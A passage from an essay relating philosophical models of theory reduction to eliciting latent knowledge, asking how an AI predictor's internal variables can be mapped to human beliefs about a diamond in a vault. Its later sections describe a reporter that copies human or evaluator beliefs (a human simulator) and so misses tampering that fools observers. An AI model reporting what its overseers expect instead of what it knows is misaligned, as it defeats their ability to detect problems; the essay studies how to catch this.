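where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Arnold Sommerfeld derived a modified version of Fresnel's laws from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The bridge law, as Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, gives it, equates the "light vector" of the older optics with the electric force vector. For materials with magnetic permeabilities *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, the ratio becomes

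(*μ*₂ tan *r* − *μ*₁ tan *i*) / (*μ*₂ tan *r* + *μ*₁ tan *i*)

If the permeabilities are equal, they cancel and the formula becomes Fresnel's. For air, water and ordinary glass they differ by only about one part in 100,000, so the variable Fresnel left out hardly ever mattered.

Sometimes the correction divides a concept. *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*, by the philosopher Ronald Endicott, recounts that until the late 1950s geneticists typically defined the gene in three ways: as the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, as the smallest piece that could recombine with its partner chromosome, and as the piece responsible for a unit of character. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA, and only the last, which geneticists named the cistron, plays roughly the role of Mendel's gene. A question about "the gene" then has no single answer until someone specifies which piece they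 mean. The same could happen to "in the vault" if the predictor had separate variables for being inside the walls and being under the vault's protection.

In later versions, published between 1977 and 2012, Schaffner extended the model to theories that science replaces. The new theory then recovers only the experimental results that people had used the old theory to explain. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston took the change in weight when something burned as a measure of the phlogiston gained or lost. The oxygen theory explains the same weight changes without anything like phlogiston.

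### The three steps of the generalized model

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues revised Schaffner's scheme into what they call the generalized Nagel–Schaffner model, which separates the derivation into three steps. These steps also apply to the toy bridge law "the diamond is in the room if and only if variable 38 equals variable 187."

1. Add assumptions about the particular situation to the reducing theory, and derive a special version of its laws. This is the image. Assuming a closed room full of air, it might be that variables 38 and 187, once equal, stay equal unless variable 12 rises above zero or variable 90 rises above 1,100.
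2. Use bridge laws to replace the reducing theory's terms. This gives the corrected theory. If variable 12 is the force on the diamond beyond what keeps it at rest, and variable 90 is its temperature in kelvins, the corrected belief is that the diamond stays in the room unless something moves it or heats it above 1,100 K.
3. Show that the corrected theory is strongly analogous to the old one.

In the gas example, the image is *pV* = (2/3)*Ne*, which contains only mechanical quantities, and the corrected theory is *pV* = *NkT*. This case is unusually simple because the corrected theory is the same as the original law.

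In the model's first step, the added assumptions must not imply the old theory by themselves or use concepts foreign to the reducing theory. The first restriction rules out the false premise that would allow Galileo's law to be derived, since "gravity is the same at every height" gives constant acceleration without Newton's law of gravitation. Similarly, an engineer may not simply assume that objects in vaults stay where they are.

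Critics have complained that "strong analogy" is vague. Tešić reports that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues also require the corrected theory to share all the old theory's essential terms and to fit the evidence at least as well. These requirements help, but they don't settle how large a numerical difference is acceptable or which terms are essential. If the corrected theory uses "diamond" and "vault" but has no term for ownership, an insurer and a physicist may disagree about whether anything essential is missing.

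The model also allows partial reductions, in which only some of the old laws have counterparts. A reporter could then answer questions about where the diamond is even if nobody has connected "thief" to anything in the predictor.

A successful reduction makes the two theories consistent and lets evidence for one support the other. In the vault example, people's long experience of diamonds staying put would support the part of the predictor's model that implies the corrected belief. The predictor's success with fires and chemistry would in turn support the corrected belief in situations that no diamond owner has seen. Both kinds of support depend on the bridge law. Tešić notes that scientists may trust the same bridge law to different degrees, and those who doubt it have less reason to accept either kind.

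### An image without bridge laws

Clifford Hooker (1981) and Paul Churchland (1979, 1985) proposed a variant that supporters call the "new wave" of reduction. They construct an image of the old theory entirely in the vocabulary of the reducing theory, then compare the two directly. For gases, the derivation ends at *pV* = (2/3)*Ne*, which does not mention temperature. Churchland adds a list of pairs, such as temperature and 2*e*/3*k*, to show which substitutions turn the image into the old law. These pairs are not premises of the derivation. A smooth enough match justifies saying that temperature is molecular energy.

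On this account, a true theory can reduce a false one, because the reduction doesn't require deducing the false one. John Bickle, another supporter, claims that the account also removes the old puzzle about what kind of statement a bridge law is.

Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, replies that the first advantage is not new, since Schaffner's model also involves deducing a corrected theory in place of the false original. The puzzle about bridge laws also remains. In smooth cases, Hooker and Churchland accept the same identities they left out of the derivation. In rough cases, they still pair terms from theories that may have almost nothing in common, and they must explain what such a pairing means. Churchland holds, for instance, that special relativity contains a convincing image of classical mechanics even though the two theories have different concepts of mass. Endicott answers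 that deducing the image does not explain how the old concept of mass maps onto the new one.

Endicott's other objection is historical. The concept of a cistron belongs to molecular genetics, but geneticists arrived at it by looking for a structure that performed the function of Mendel's gene. If theories at different levels shape each other like this, it's hard to say that the image uses only the lower theory's concepts. Without that requirement, Endicott argues, the new-wave account is the same as Schaffner's model. In *Post-Structuralist Angst* (2001), Endicott adds that Bickle unknowingly gives up the requirement in his own version, because he treats theories as sets of the things they describe, and when a reduction succeeds, the old and new theories describe some of the same things.

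A similar objection doesn't depend on history. A rich theory implies infinitely many statements, and most of them aren't images of anything anyone has believed. To pick out *pV* = (2/3)*Ne* as the image of the gas law, a physicist must already suspect that *e* plays the role of temperature. So a bridge law seems to guide the search even if it never appears as a premise.

Supporters of the new wave could correctly reply that a derivation's validity does not depend on how someone found it. But the further claim that the result is an image of the gas law still depends on the pairs. Similarity of form is not enough to support that claim. As Schaffner pointed out in 1967, thermodynamics, hydrodynamics and the economics of exchange might share a formal structure without any of them reducing to another.

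Even so, an account of reduction might need bridge laws and still differ from Nagel's. *Does functional reduction need bridge laws?* argues that this is true of Kim and Lewis's functional reduction. If that is right, Endicott also needs the historical argument to show that the new wave adds nothing.

For a reporter, it makes little difference whether the bridge law is a premise or a later entry in a list of pairs. Someone still has to connect variables 38 and 187 to the diamond correctly, because a list of word substitutions could produce fluent answers about the wrong thing.

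Still, following Hooker and Churchland's order of work would be sensible. Engineers can check on thousands of new runs, without anyone labeling a video, whether variables 38 and 187 stay equal when the image implies they should. They can then test the link to the diamond separately. If the reporter later gives a wrong answer, they are more likely to find out whether the law or the translation was wrong.

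### The second law of thermodynamics

The correction to the law of free fall is a small change in number, but in thermodynamics the correction changes what sort of law it is. According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In Ludwig Boltzmann's account, entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Suppose a partition keeps a gas in the left half of a box. Removing the partition gives each of the *N* molecules twice as much room, so *W* grows by a factor of 2 to the power *N* and the entropy rises by *Nk* ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin for a mole of gas.

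Mechanics does not imply that entropy never falls. If one reversed the velocity of every molecule after the gas had spread out, the molecules would retrace their paths into the left half, and the entropy would fall. The laws of mechanics allow this motion as well as the original one. Henri Poincaré also proved that a mechanical system with a fixed energy, confined to a limited region, will almost always return as close as one likes to its starting state, although for a box of gas the wait is extremely long.

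The physicist Ernst Mach saw the conflict as a reason not to take the mechanical theory too seriously. Physicists eventually corrected the second law instead. If they had insisted on recovering the old law exactly, they would have rejected the better theory. Under the corrected, statistical law, the entropy of an isolated system is overwhelmingly unlikely to fall by a noticeable amount. If ten molecules move independently in a box, all of them are in the left half about once in every 1,000 looks. With 100 molecules, the chance is about one in 10³⁰, and a real box contains far more. The corrected law explains why nobody has seen a roomful of air gather in one corner, and it correctly allows brief falls in entropy in very small systems.

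Even the statistical law needs assumptions that mechanics does not supply, including one about which arrangements are probable and one about the past. Because the laws of mechanics work the same way in both directions of time, the reasoning that implies entropy will probably be higher tomorrow also implies that it was probably higher yesterday. Many physicists and philosophers avoid this conclusion by assuming that the universe began with extremely low entropy.

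Philosophers disagree about how well the second law of thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues count this reduction as an instance of their model. Giovanni Valente questioned this in 2021 by distinguishing the second law from the tendency of isolated systems to settle into equilibrium, sometimes called the "minus first law". Deriving one does not automatically derive the other. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations of the second law, one from classical and one from quantum statistical mechanics, and judged both partially successful.

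A 2026 essay argues against the hope that capable AI systems will all arrive at the same concepts because nature determines which ones are useful. The gas is supposed to be the best case for that hope, but physicists have to divide the continuous range of positions and speeds into cells before they can count arrangements, and mechanics does not determine how. The reduction also relies on the assumption about the early universe, and the standard counting argument works only for particles that barely interact. The essay concludes that such reductions involve choices that different observers could make differently, so they do not provide one mapping that holds for every observer.

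The size of the cells seems the weakest part of this argument. Smaller cells add the same constant to the entropy before and after the gas expands, so the rise is still *Nk* ln 2. The choice of which large-scale quantities to track matters more. If the two halves of a box contain gases that differ only in a way that special instruments can detect, removing the partition raises the entropy for physicists who track the difference but not for those who don't.

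The vault's owner is interested in diamonds and not in the arrangement of atoms in the air. That interest settles many of the choices in the mapping, which doesn't need to be one that every possible observer would accept. But someone has to supply the interest, because it isn't in the predictor's physics. This counts against the May 2026 proposal's idea that matching two models of physics will produce a single canonical correspondence.

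### Winther's objection

In Schaffner's model, the corrected theory must resemble the old theory strongly enough to count as a version of it, and must also connect to the reducing theory through bridge laws that pair terms one to one. Rasmus Winther argues in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction* (2009) that no corrected theory can do both when the old and reducing theories differ greatly.

Schaffner's treatment of dominance in genetics shows the difficulty. In classical genetics, a version of a gene is dominant if its effect appears even when the organism also carries a different version. Schaffner linked dominance to a combination of DNA sequences, amino-acid sequences and the chemical causation between them. This link is simple enough to use in a deduction, but only on the assumption that nothing else in the cell affects the result. Winther thinks that when a link is simple, the complexity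 always reappears elsewhere, either in unstated links or background conditions, or in the change from the old theory to the corrected one.

Winther considers three ways to avoid this problem. The first is to deny that the theories are far apart, but interesting reductions usually connect distant theories, and Winther expects cases at a suitable middle distance to be rare. The second is to relax the demand for resemblance, which would make it unclear whether the corrected theory was still a version of the old one. The third is to relax the rules of deduction, which would abandon the standards that motivated the model.

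The objection is strongest against short, one-to-one links. A reporter can use a very long bridge law, like the one for a million-cell object in the Game of Life. The corrected beliefs about diamonds could then stay close to what people already think because the link would contain the complexity, although someone would still have to check the whole link. Winther suggests rebuilding Schaffner's model for mathematical biology rather than discarding it. That would require an explicit measure of the distance between theories, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two theories are close enough for both demands to hold.

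## Measuring how closely the corrected theory matches the human one

The simplest way to measure how well a machine variable matches "the diamond is present" is to count how often the two agree. As an invented example, suppose engineers have 10,000 ordinary cases and 100 in which someone tampered with the camera, and they know where the diamond was in every case. The camera shows a diamond in all 100 tampering cases, but the diamond is there in only 30 of them. The engineers compare three variables.

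| Variable | Right in ordinary cases | Right in tampering cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,990 of 10,000 | 60 of 100 | 99.50% |
| B (what the camera shows) | 10,000 of 10,000 | 30 of 100 | 99.31% |
| C | 9,930 of 10,000 | 98 of 100 | 99.29% |

C ranks last on the overall score, although it is the only one that would be much use against thieves. On the tampering cases, A does worse than always answering "gone", which would be right 70 times.

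A variable's overall score depends partly on the mix of cases. Fewer than 1% of these cases involve tampering. C scores higher than A once that share passes about 1.6%, and if half of all cases involved tampering, A would be right 80% of the time and C 99%. The owner can't rely on the mix staying the same, because a thief who learns where the reporter fails will produce more of those cases.

It is therefore better to score each kind of case separately. The smaller group also needs more than its 100 cases, since 60 correct answers are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 50% to 69%.

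### Agreement on laws

Engineers usually won't know where the diamond was unless they staged the tampering themselves, but they can still check whether a variable obeys the laws people believe. To test line 1 of the diamond list, that the diamond stays put unless something moves it, they can take runs in which nothing in the predictor's model moves or burns the diamond and count how often the variable changes anyway.

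Engineers need to score a variable on both cases and laws, because it can do well on one and badly on the other. B is right in every ordinary case but violates line 1 when someone covers the lens. A variable stuck at "present" always satisfies line 1 but is wrong whenever there is a theft.

A law score also needs a specified length of time. If a variable has a 0.1% chance of changing for no reason in any given minute, it obeys line 1 in 99.9% of one-minute tests. But it has only about a 24% chance of going a whole day without such a change.

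The definition of reduction given by Rosaler, in *Local Reduction in Physics*, includes a time limit of this kind. Rosaler compares two models of a single physical system, because different systems may need different derivations even when the same two theories describe them all. Each model has a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. The low-level rule takes a state *x* to the state *D*ₗ(*x*, *t*) after a time *t*, and the high-level rule *D*ₕ does the same for high-level states. A function *B*, the bridge map, turns low-level states into high-level ones. The high-level model reduces to the low-level one if

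|*B*(*D*ₗ(*x*, *t*)) − *D*ₕ(*B*(*x*), *t*)| < 2*δ*

for every time *t* from 0 to *τ* and every *x* in a stated set of starting states.

The formula compares two ways of answering the same question. To predict where the diamond in the vault will be in an hour, engineers could run the predictor's model forward an hour and then read off the diamond's location. They could also read off its current location and use people's beliefs to work out where it will be. The two answers must be within 2*δ* of each other.

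The factor of 2 appears because *δ* is the most the high-level model can differ from the real system. If the low-level model is at least as accurate, both are within *δ* of that system, so they can't be more than 2*δ* apart.

Any two models would pass this test if someone could make *δ* large enough and *τ* short enough. Rosaler replies that nobody is free to do so, because *δ*, *τ* and the starting states come from observing how well the high-level model follows the real system. This makes reduction a three-way relation between the two models and the part of the world they describe. In the vault, the predictor has to agree with people's beliefs only where those beliefs work. But *δ* is a guess for situations nobody has been able to check, which weakens Rosaler's reply.

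### A bound that runs out

One of Rosaler's examples reduces Newton's mechanics to special relativity for a charged particle. The bridge map leaves position and momentum unchanged, and the starting states are those in which the particle moves far slower than light.

Suppose a constant force pushes an object from rest with an initial acceleration *a* of 9.81 m/s². Newton's theory and relativity give the object the same momentum at every moment, but its speed grows more slowly in relativity, so it falls behind the position Newton's theory predicts. The gap after time *t* is approximately *a*³*t*⁴/(8*c*²).

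| Time | Distance by Newton's theory | Gap between the two theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63,600 km | 22 cm |
| 1 day | 36.6 million km | 73 km |
| 30 days | 33 billion km | 59 million km |

If we allow the positions to differ by up to 1 km, the reduction holds for about 8.2 hours. Allowing 10 km extends this to only about 14.6 hours.

Comparing the two models' rates of change is often easier than following the models for a long time. Rosaler argues that if the rates never differ by more than *η*, the gap after time *τ* is at most *ητ*. This bound is too low when a small gap causes a larger one, as in chaotic systems. If nearby states of the high-level model can separate at a rate *L*, the general bound is *η*(e^(*Lτ*) − 1)/*L*. With *L* equal to 1 per hour, this is about 2,200 times as large as *ητ* after ten hours. A good score over short steps therefore guarantees little about long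 periods unless we also know how fast errors grow.

In another example, Rosaler derives laws for the centres of mass of large bodies, such as planets, from laws for the particles inside them. Here *B* averages the particles' positions, weighted by mass, and adds up their momenta. The derivation works if each body is small compared with the distance over which the forces on it change noticeably.

If the predictor tracked the diamond's atoms, a reporter could locate the diamond in the same way, by averaging their positions. But if someone ground the diamond to powder and scattered it, the average would still give a position, perhaps inside the vault. So the reporter has to check that the bridge map works for the predictor's state.

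Rosaler does not consider the bound sufficient for reduction, because a translated quantity should also behave correctly in other ways. For example, if engineers rotate their description of the vault by 90 degrees before giving it to the predictor, the reported position of the diamond should rotate with it.

### Closeness without a distance

Rosaler's formula requires subtracting one state from another. Positions can be subtracted, but many beliefs about the vault have no obvious numerical distance between them. For example, it is hard to say how far "a thief has to pass the door" is from "a thief has to pass the door or the air duct".

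Wolfgang Balzer, C. Ulises Moulines and Joseph Sneed give a more general treatment in *An Architectonic for Science* (1987), a work of the structuralist school in the philosophy of science, which describes a theory by a set of models rather than a set of sentences. A potential model is any situation that can be described in the theory's vocabulary, and an actual model is one that also obeys the theory's laws. In Kepler's theory, for example, any set of planetary paths is a potential model, but only elliptical paths with the right speeds and periods form an actual model.

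They define approximation with "blurs". A blur is a set of pairs of potential models that count as indistinguishable at some level of precision. Each model is indistinguishable from itself, and the order of a pair doesn't matter. For every blur there must also be a finer one such that, if the finer blur pairs model A with B and B with C, the coarser blur pairs A with C. This lets scientists compare levels of precision without assigning numbers. Scientists decide which blurs are admissible for their purposes.

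In simplified form, an old theory reduces approximately to a new one if every situation that obeys the new laws, when described in the old vocabulary, lies within an admissible blur of some situation that obeys the old laws.

Kepler's third law, for example, relates the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun to the size of its orbit, with the same constant for every planet. In Newton's theory, that time also depends slightly on the planet's mass. If we consider each planet alone with the Sun, Jupiter's year is about two days shorter than it would be if Jupiter had almost no mass, and the Earth's is 47 seconds shorter. A blur of 0.1% covers both differences, but a blur of one minute covers only the Earth's.

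In the vault example, an admissible blur could leave out the exact second of a theft, but never whether a theft happened. With a single error score, a large improvement in timing could make up for a missed theft.

However, the definition does not specify which blurs to admit. It also does not ensure that the two theories are about the same things, so Bickle, who builds on this framework, adds conditions on how the things described by one theory correspond to those described by the other.

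### Carrying a goal to a new model

A goal such as keeping the diamond can also lose its clear meaning when it refers to states in an agent's old model and the agent adopts a better one. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

In de Blanc's method, each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a table *A* gives the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state. The agent needs a map *φ* from new states to old ones. If the map is uncertain, it gives the probabilities that a new state corresponds to each of several old ones, and the new state's value is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

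The method also uses a map *ψ* in the other direction, from old states to new ones. A search then looks for the pair of maps that makes this total as small as possible, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new:

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *ψT*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*ψ*)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*ψ*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all states. The divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero only if the two match exactly. *ψT*₀ˣ*φ* means translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. The terms in square brackets therefore measure agreement on laws, and the last two measure agreement on what the agent senses.

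In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, squares 2 and 4 correspond to old squares 2 and 3 respectively, and the middle square corresponds to each of these with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other square has a value of 0, as one would hope.

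The mapping preserves the goal better than the laws. In the new corridor, one step to the right from the middle always leads to square 4. When the same step is calculated through the old model, de Blanc's numbers give a probability of only 36% for square 4, 50% for the right end, and 14% for staying in the middle. The goal is preserved because it depends only on the ends, where the match is nearly exact. An agent that wanted to stand on old square 2 instead would now give full value to new square 2 and half value to the middle.

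De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. Its advantage over an average across cases is that it counts each state once, however rarely the agent visits it. The agent has the same senses and actions in both models, which links the models and stops the search from swapping left and right. But the method couldn't distinguish a diamond from a fake if no sequence of actions would ever make them look different.

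### How much support a match passes on

In 2011, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann used a Bayes net to model how a successful reduction lets evidence for one theory support the other. Tešić objects that their model makes the image and the corrected theory true or false together. This would make reduction run in both directions and rule out partial reductions.

Tešić's version gives the bridge law its own probability, *b*. Suppose some new evidence raises the probability of the predictor's model. Rearranging Tešić's result gives

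rise for the human theory = rise for the predictor's model × (*p*₁ − *q*₁) × *b*(1 − *a*) × (*p*₂ − *q*₂)

- *p*₁ is the probability that the image holds if the predictor's model is true, and *q*₁ is the same probability if the model is false.
- *a* is the probability that the corrected theory holds anyway if the image or the bridge law is false.
- *p*₂ is the probability of the human theory if the corrected theory is true, and *q*₂ is its probability if the corrected theory is false.

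Suppose the predictor forecasts a series of fires correctly, which raises the probability of its model by 12 percentage points. With invented values of 0.75 for *p*₁ − *q*₁, 0.7 for *b*, 0.1 for *a* and 0.7 for *p*₂ − *q*₂, the probability of the human theory rises by about 4 points. Someone who considers the bridge law half as probable should raise the human theory's probability by only half as much.

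The closeness of the two theories affects the formula through *p*₂ − *q*₂. Galileo's law contradicts the corrected law of free fall, so if the corrected law is true, the probability of Galileo's law is zero. Taken literally, the formula then turns evidence for Newton's theory into evidence against Galileo's law. One can avoid this by taking "the human theory" to mean that people's beliefs are accurate to within a stated tolerance, but someone then has to choose that tolerance before calculating how much support passes between the theories.

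### When a counterpart must exist

It would help to know in advance that the predictor must contain something that corresponds to the diamond. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this is certain. The theorem concerns latent variables, which are unobserved variables that a model uses to explain observations.

Suppose two models assign exactly the same probabilities to a pair of observations, such as the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas. The theorem uses two conditions.

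- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the variable. Each portion of the gas gives the same temperature.
- **Mediation:** once one knows the variable, the observations are independent. If the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other.

If a variable in the first model meets the redundancy condition and the second model's variables meet the mediation condition, those variables fully determine the first model's variable. This is because both observations contain the information about temperature, and anything they share in the second model has to pass through its variables.

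Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They also prove a converse. If a variable in the first model mediates and is guaranteed to have a counterpart in every possible second model that mediates, it must also be redundant. A second model could use the whole first observation as its latent variable, or the whole second one, so each observation must be enough to work out the variable.

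The theorem also covers approximate cases, with errors measured in bits. If mediation fails by *ε*₁ and redundancy by at most *ε*₂ for each observation, the second model's variables leave at most *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂ bits of uncertainty about the first model's variable. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits. A standard inequality limits the error rate of the best guess to half the number of bits, so the best guess from the bias would be wrong at most about 6% of the time.

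Redundancy is a strict condition, because even 1,000 flips of a coin don't reveal its exact bias. A weaker, "stochastic" version requires only that each observation adds no information about the variable once the other is known. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, used AI models to prove that if a variable approximately meets the conditions with this weaker version, then another variable approximately meets the strict ones, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others soon reduced the factor to 96. With that factor, a total error of 0.01 bits for the weaker version guarantees only that the error for the strict one is at most 0.96 bits, which is almost as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question can contain. Lorell's tests suggest that the true factor is closer to 2, which would make the guarantee far more useful.

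The assumption that both models make the same predictions is harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents with different views of a million-bit channel. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but one agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the other's contains none.

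This may be less alarming than it sounds, because 50 bits of evidence is enough to make someone abandon a near certainty. The post also describes a way to construct latents that stay close when the agents' predictions are close, although the guarantee weakens as the number of observations grows. But an owner who thinks a camera hack is almost impossible could be in a similar position to one of these agents if the predictor's model includes a hack.

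Applying the theorem to the vault requires choosing the two observations. The camera picture and the reading of the scale under the pedestal are convenient because people can check predictions about both. But then the camera picture alone has to be enough to work out whether the diamond is there, and after a successful hack it isn't. The error can still be small. If the diamond is missing in 1% of the cases in which the camera shows it, the picture leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is there, even though that 1% includes every hidden theft.

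The observations could instead be the complete states of the room now and a minute later. The air molecules will have moved, but the diamond will normally still be there, so either state is enough to work out whether it is present. This solves the problem with the camera, but people and the predictor now have to agree about details of the room that no sensor records. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* raises the same general difficulty, that people often care about things that cannot be determined from typical sensors.

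## Telling a reduction from a copy of human beliefs

So far, a closer match with what people believe has counted in favour of a bridge law. This criterion can mislead once the predictor models people. Suppose a guard sits in view of the vault's camera, watching a monitor. The next minute of video depends on whether the guard will yawn or reach for the alarm, which depends on whether the guard thinks the diamond is safe. To predict the video, the predictor might therefore have one variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal and another for whether the guard believes it is.

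The belief variable fits the human theory better than the diamond variable does. Suppose a hidden heater burns the diamond while the camera replays old footage. The diamond variable changes although nothing has moved the diamond, which violates line 1 of the diamond list. The belief variable stays the same, because the guard accepts line 1 and has seen nothing move. People who hold a theory tend to revise their beliefs in line with it, so a variable that tracks their beliefs fits the theory almost perfectly, even where the theory is wrong. It also matches the labels best if the people labeling the videos make the same mistakes as the guard.

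A reporter that uses this variable gives the same answers as a human simulator, but it doesn't have to compute what an observer would conclude. It only looks up the conclusion that the predictor has already computed. Penalties on long or slow reporters therefore won't remove this kind of reporter, and may favour it.

A predictor trained only on observations of an empty room may contain no copy of its owner's beliefs. But Christiano and colleagues take a model to understand people's words if it can predict how they would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions. So the predictors that best understand the owner's question are also likely to contain a copy of the owner's beliefs.

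*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about how training can produce this result. The paper calls an AI an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable. A human simulator does this when the evaluator is a person.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all situations is an evaluation simulator. This is close to true by definition, since the reward is for agreeing with the evaluator.
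- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless the method has some way to choose between equally capable AIs. For example, an engineer might label every piece of code in the training data correctly but miss a subtle flaw that somebody later hides in a program.

Both theorems assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the problem would remain even if nobody had to translate between two models. But the theorems apply to methods that use only an AI's answers to evaluate it, while reduction also involves examining the predictor's internals.

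### Looking for corrections

Schaffner requires a corrected theory to improve on the old one and explain its errors. A copy of human beliefs fails this requirement because it corrects nothing. We therefore have reason to distrust a link that reproduces everything people believe, including their mistakes.

Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 30 wrong. Engineers then open the vault each time to find out where the diamond really was.

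| Variable | Agrees with the labels | Right about the diamond | Right when it disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond's location | 960 | 990 | 30 of 40 |
| Guard's belief | 1,000 | 970 | never disagrees |
| A noisy variable | 960 | 932 | 1 of 40 |

The guard's belief agrees with the labels most often, and the other two tie. The last column separates all three, and the engineers could have filled it in by opening the vault in at most 80 of the 1,000 cases.

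Schaffner also demands an explanation. If the predictor's model implies that the camera was replaying old footage in those 30 cases, it explains why people were wrong then and right the rest of the time. Thirty corrections with no common cause would be less convincing.

The test can also reject the right variable. Early in training, a predictor may be less accurate about diamonds than people are, and using its diamond variable will then make people's predictions worse. Schaffner's condition is useful only once the predictor is more accurate than people on the question being tested.

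A more serious limit is that someone must be able to open the vault and recognise what is inside. Suppose an auditor inspects the diamond after every tenth run. The predictor may then contain a variable for what the auditor would conclude. This variable passes the test because it corrects the guard's mistakes and the corrections have good explanations, but it is wrong whenever a fake is good enough to fool the auditor. Checking against a better-informed person therefore can't expose a copy of that person's own beliefs, though it can expose a copy of a less informed person's.

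Engineers can learn more by causing mistakes on purpose. They could show people doctored videos, collect their labels, and check which of the AI's variables match the truth instead of the labels. Such a variable is not a copy of what those people believed, although it might be a copy of what the engineers believe. It may also still fail on mistakes that nobody knows how to stage, which worry the owner most.

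### Making almost any sentence true

One essay on ELK from a logician's point of view describes another way to get a perfect match that doesn't require the predictor to model people. Logicians interpret a language by choosing an object for each name and a set of objects for each predicate, such as "is in the vault". The interpretation makes each sentence true or false. If the objects are parts of the predictor and the sentences are people's answers, training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes the answers true.

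Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of names and predicates, is true under some interpretation, and logicians have general procedures for constructing one. There are usually many such interpretations. In the essay's example of one, "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs.

Some scrambled interpretations are harmless. Suppose "diamond" refers to the egg, and "in the vault" refers to whatever would be in the vault if the egg and the diamond traded places. Then "the diamond is in the vault" is true in exactly the same cases as before, so the owner still gets the right answer.

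The danger is that a reporter could change its interpretation to fit the labels. It could predict what people would say about a video and then construct an interpretation under which they are right. After a theft that nobody can detect, people would say that the diamond is in the vault, so the reporter would interpret "diamond" as something that is still there, perhaps the pedestal. Its answer would be true under that interpretation but useless to the owner. The essay suggests that a reporter might even learn to construct such interpretations without explicitly simulating people.

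If any function of the predictor's state may serve as a bridge law, the labels are easy to fit. Suppose the predictor is in a different state for each of 100 videos. Then for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of yes-or-no labels, some function of its state reproduces the whole list, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a reduction. More labels and a preference for simple functions will rule out many accidental matches, such as an egg variable that happened to correlate with the diamond in training. They may not rule out a general procedure for constructing interpretations, because it can fit the new labels too.

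Nagel's conditions help here if the same bridge law has to apply in every run. If the interpretation changes from run to run, the terms in the laws about diamonds don't refer to anything fixed. But a match in structure alone is not enough. One reason is Schaffner's point that unrelated theories can share a form. The mathematician Max Newman gave a broader reason in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell that one can give any large enough collection of objects any structure by choosing suitable relations.

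The essay proposes training the reporter on the answers of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs. Engineers would ask the reporter what some small part of the predictor does, grade its answer against an expert's, and gradually move on to larger parts. The reporter's answers would then have to depend on how the predictor works, instead of on any interpretation that fits. But the reporter would also learn any mistakes the experts make consistently, and the method requires experts who can reliably interpret large parts of a network.

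The essay also suggests following the predictor's variables from when they form. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Similarly, engineers who know that the next stage of training will teach the predictor to recognise cats can look for the parts that begin to respond to cats, then track them.

For the vault, engineers could first train the predictor on videos in which a machine moves a diamond in plain view, with no people and no tampering. A variable that forms at this stage is unlikely to be a copy of anyone's beliefs, because the predictor has not yet had to predict people's behavior. Later training could still change what the variable does, so the engineers would need to keep checking it.

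### Changing the variable

Engineers can also set a variable in the predictor to the value it would have if the diamond were gone, recompute everything that depends on it, and look at the new predictions. If the variable represents the diamond, the predicted weight on the scale should fall. If it represents the guard's belief, the predictor should predict that the guard reaches for the alarm while the scale reading stays the same.

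In a proposal that won a prize from the Alignment Research Center, Abram Demski uses the reporter to choose the intervention. Engineers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter change its answer to one question. They then recompute what follows from that change and check how the reporter answers other questions.

We still need to restrict the bridge law when we test it with interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any reversible map between a network's internal state and an algorithm's variables, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task can pass the intervention tests for every algorithm that solves it. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, but they also found such maps in practice. Even untrained language models with random weights scored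 100% on tests of an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, although these models couldn't do the task.

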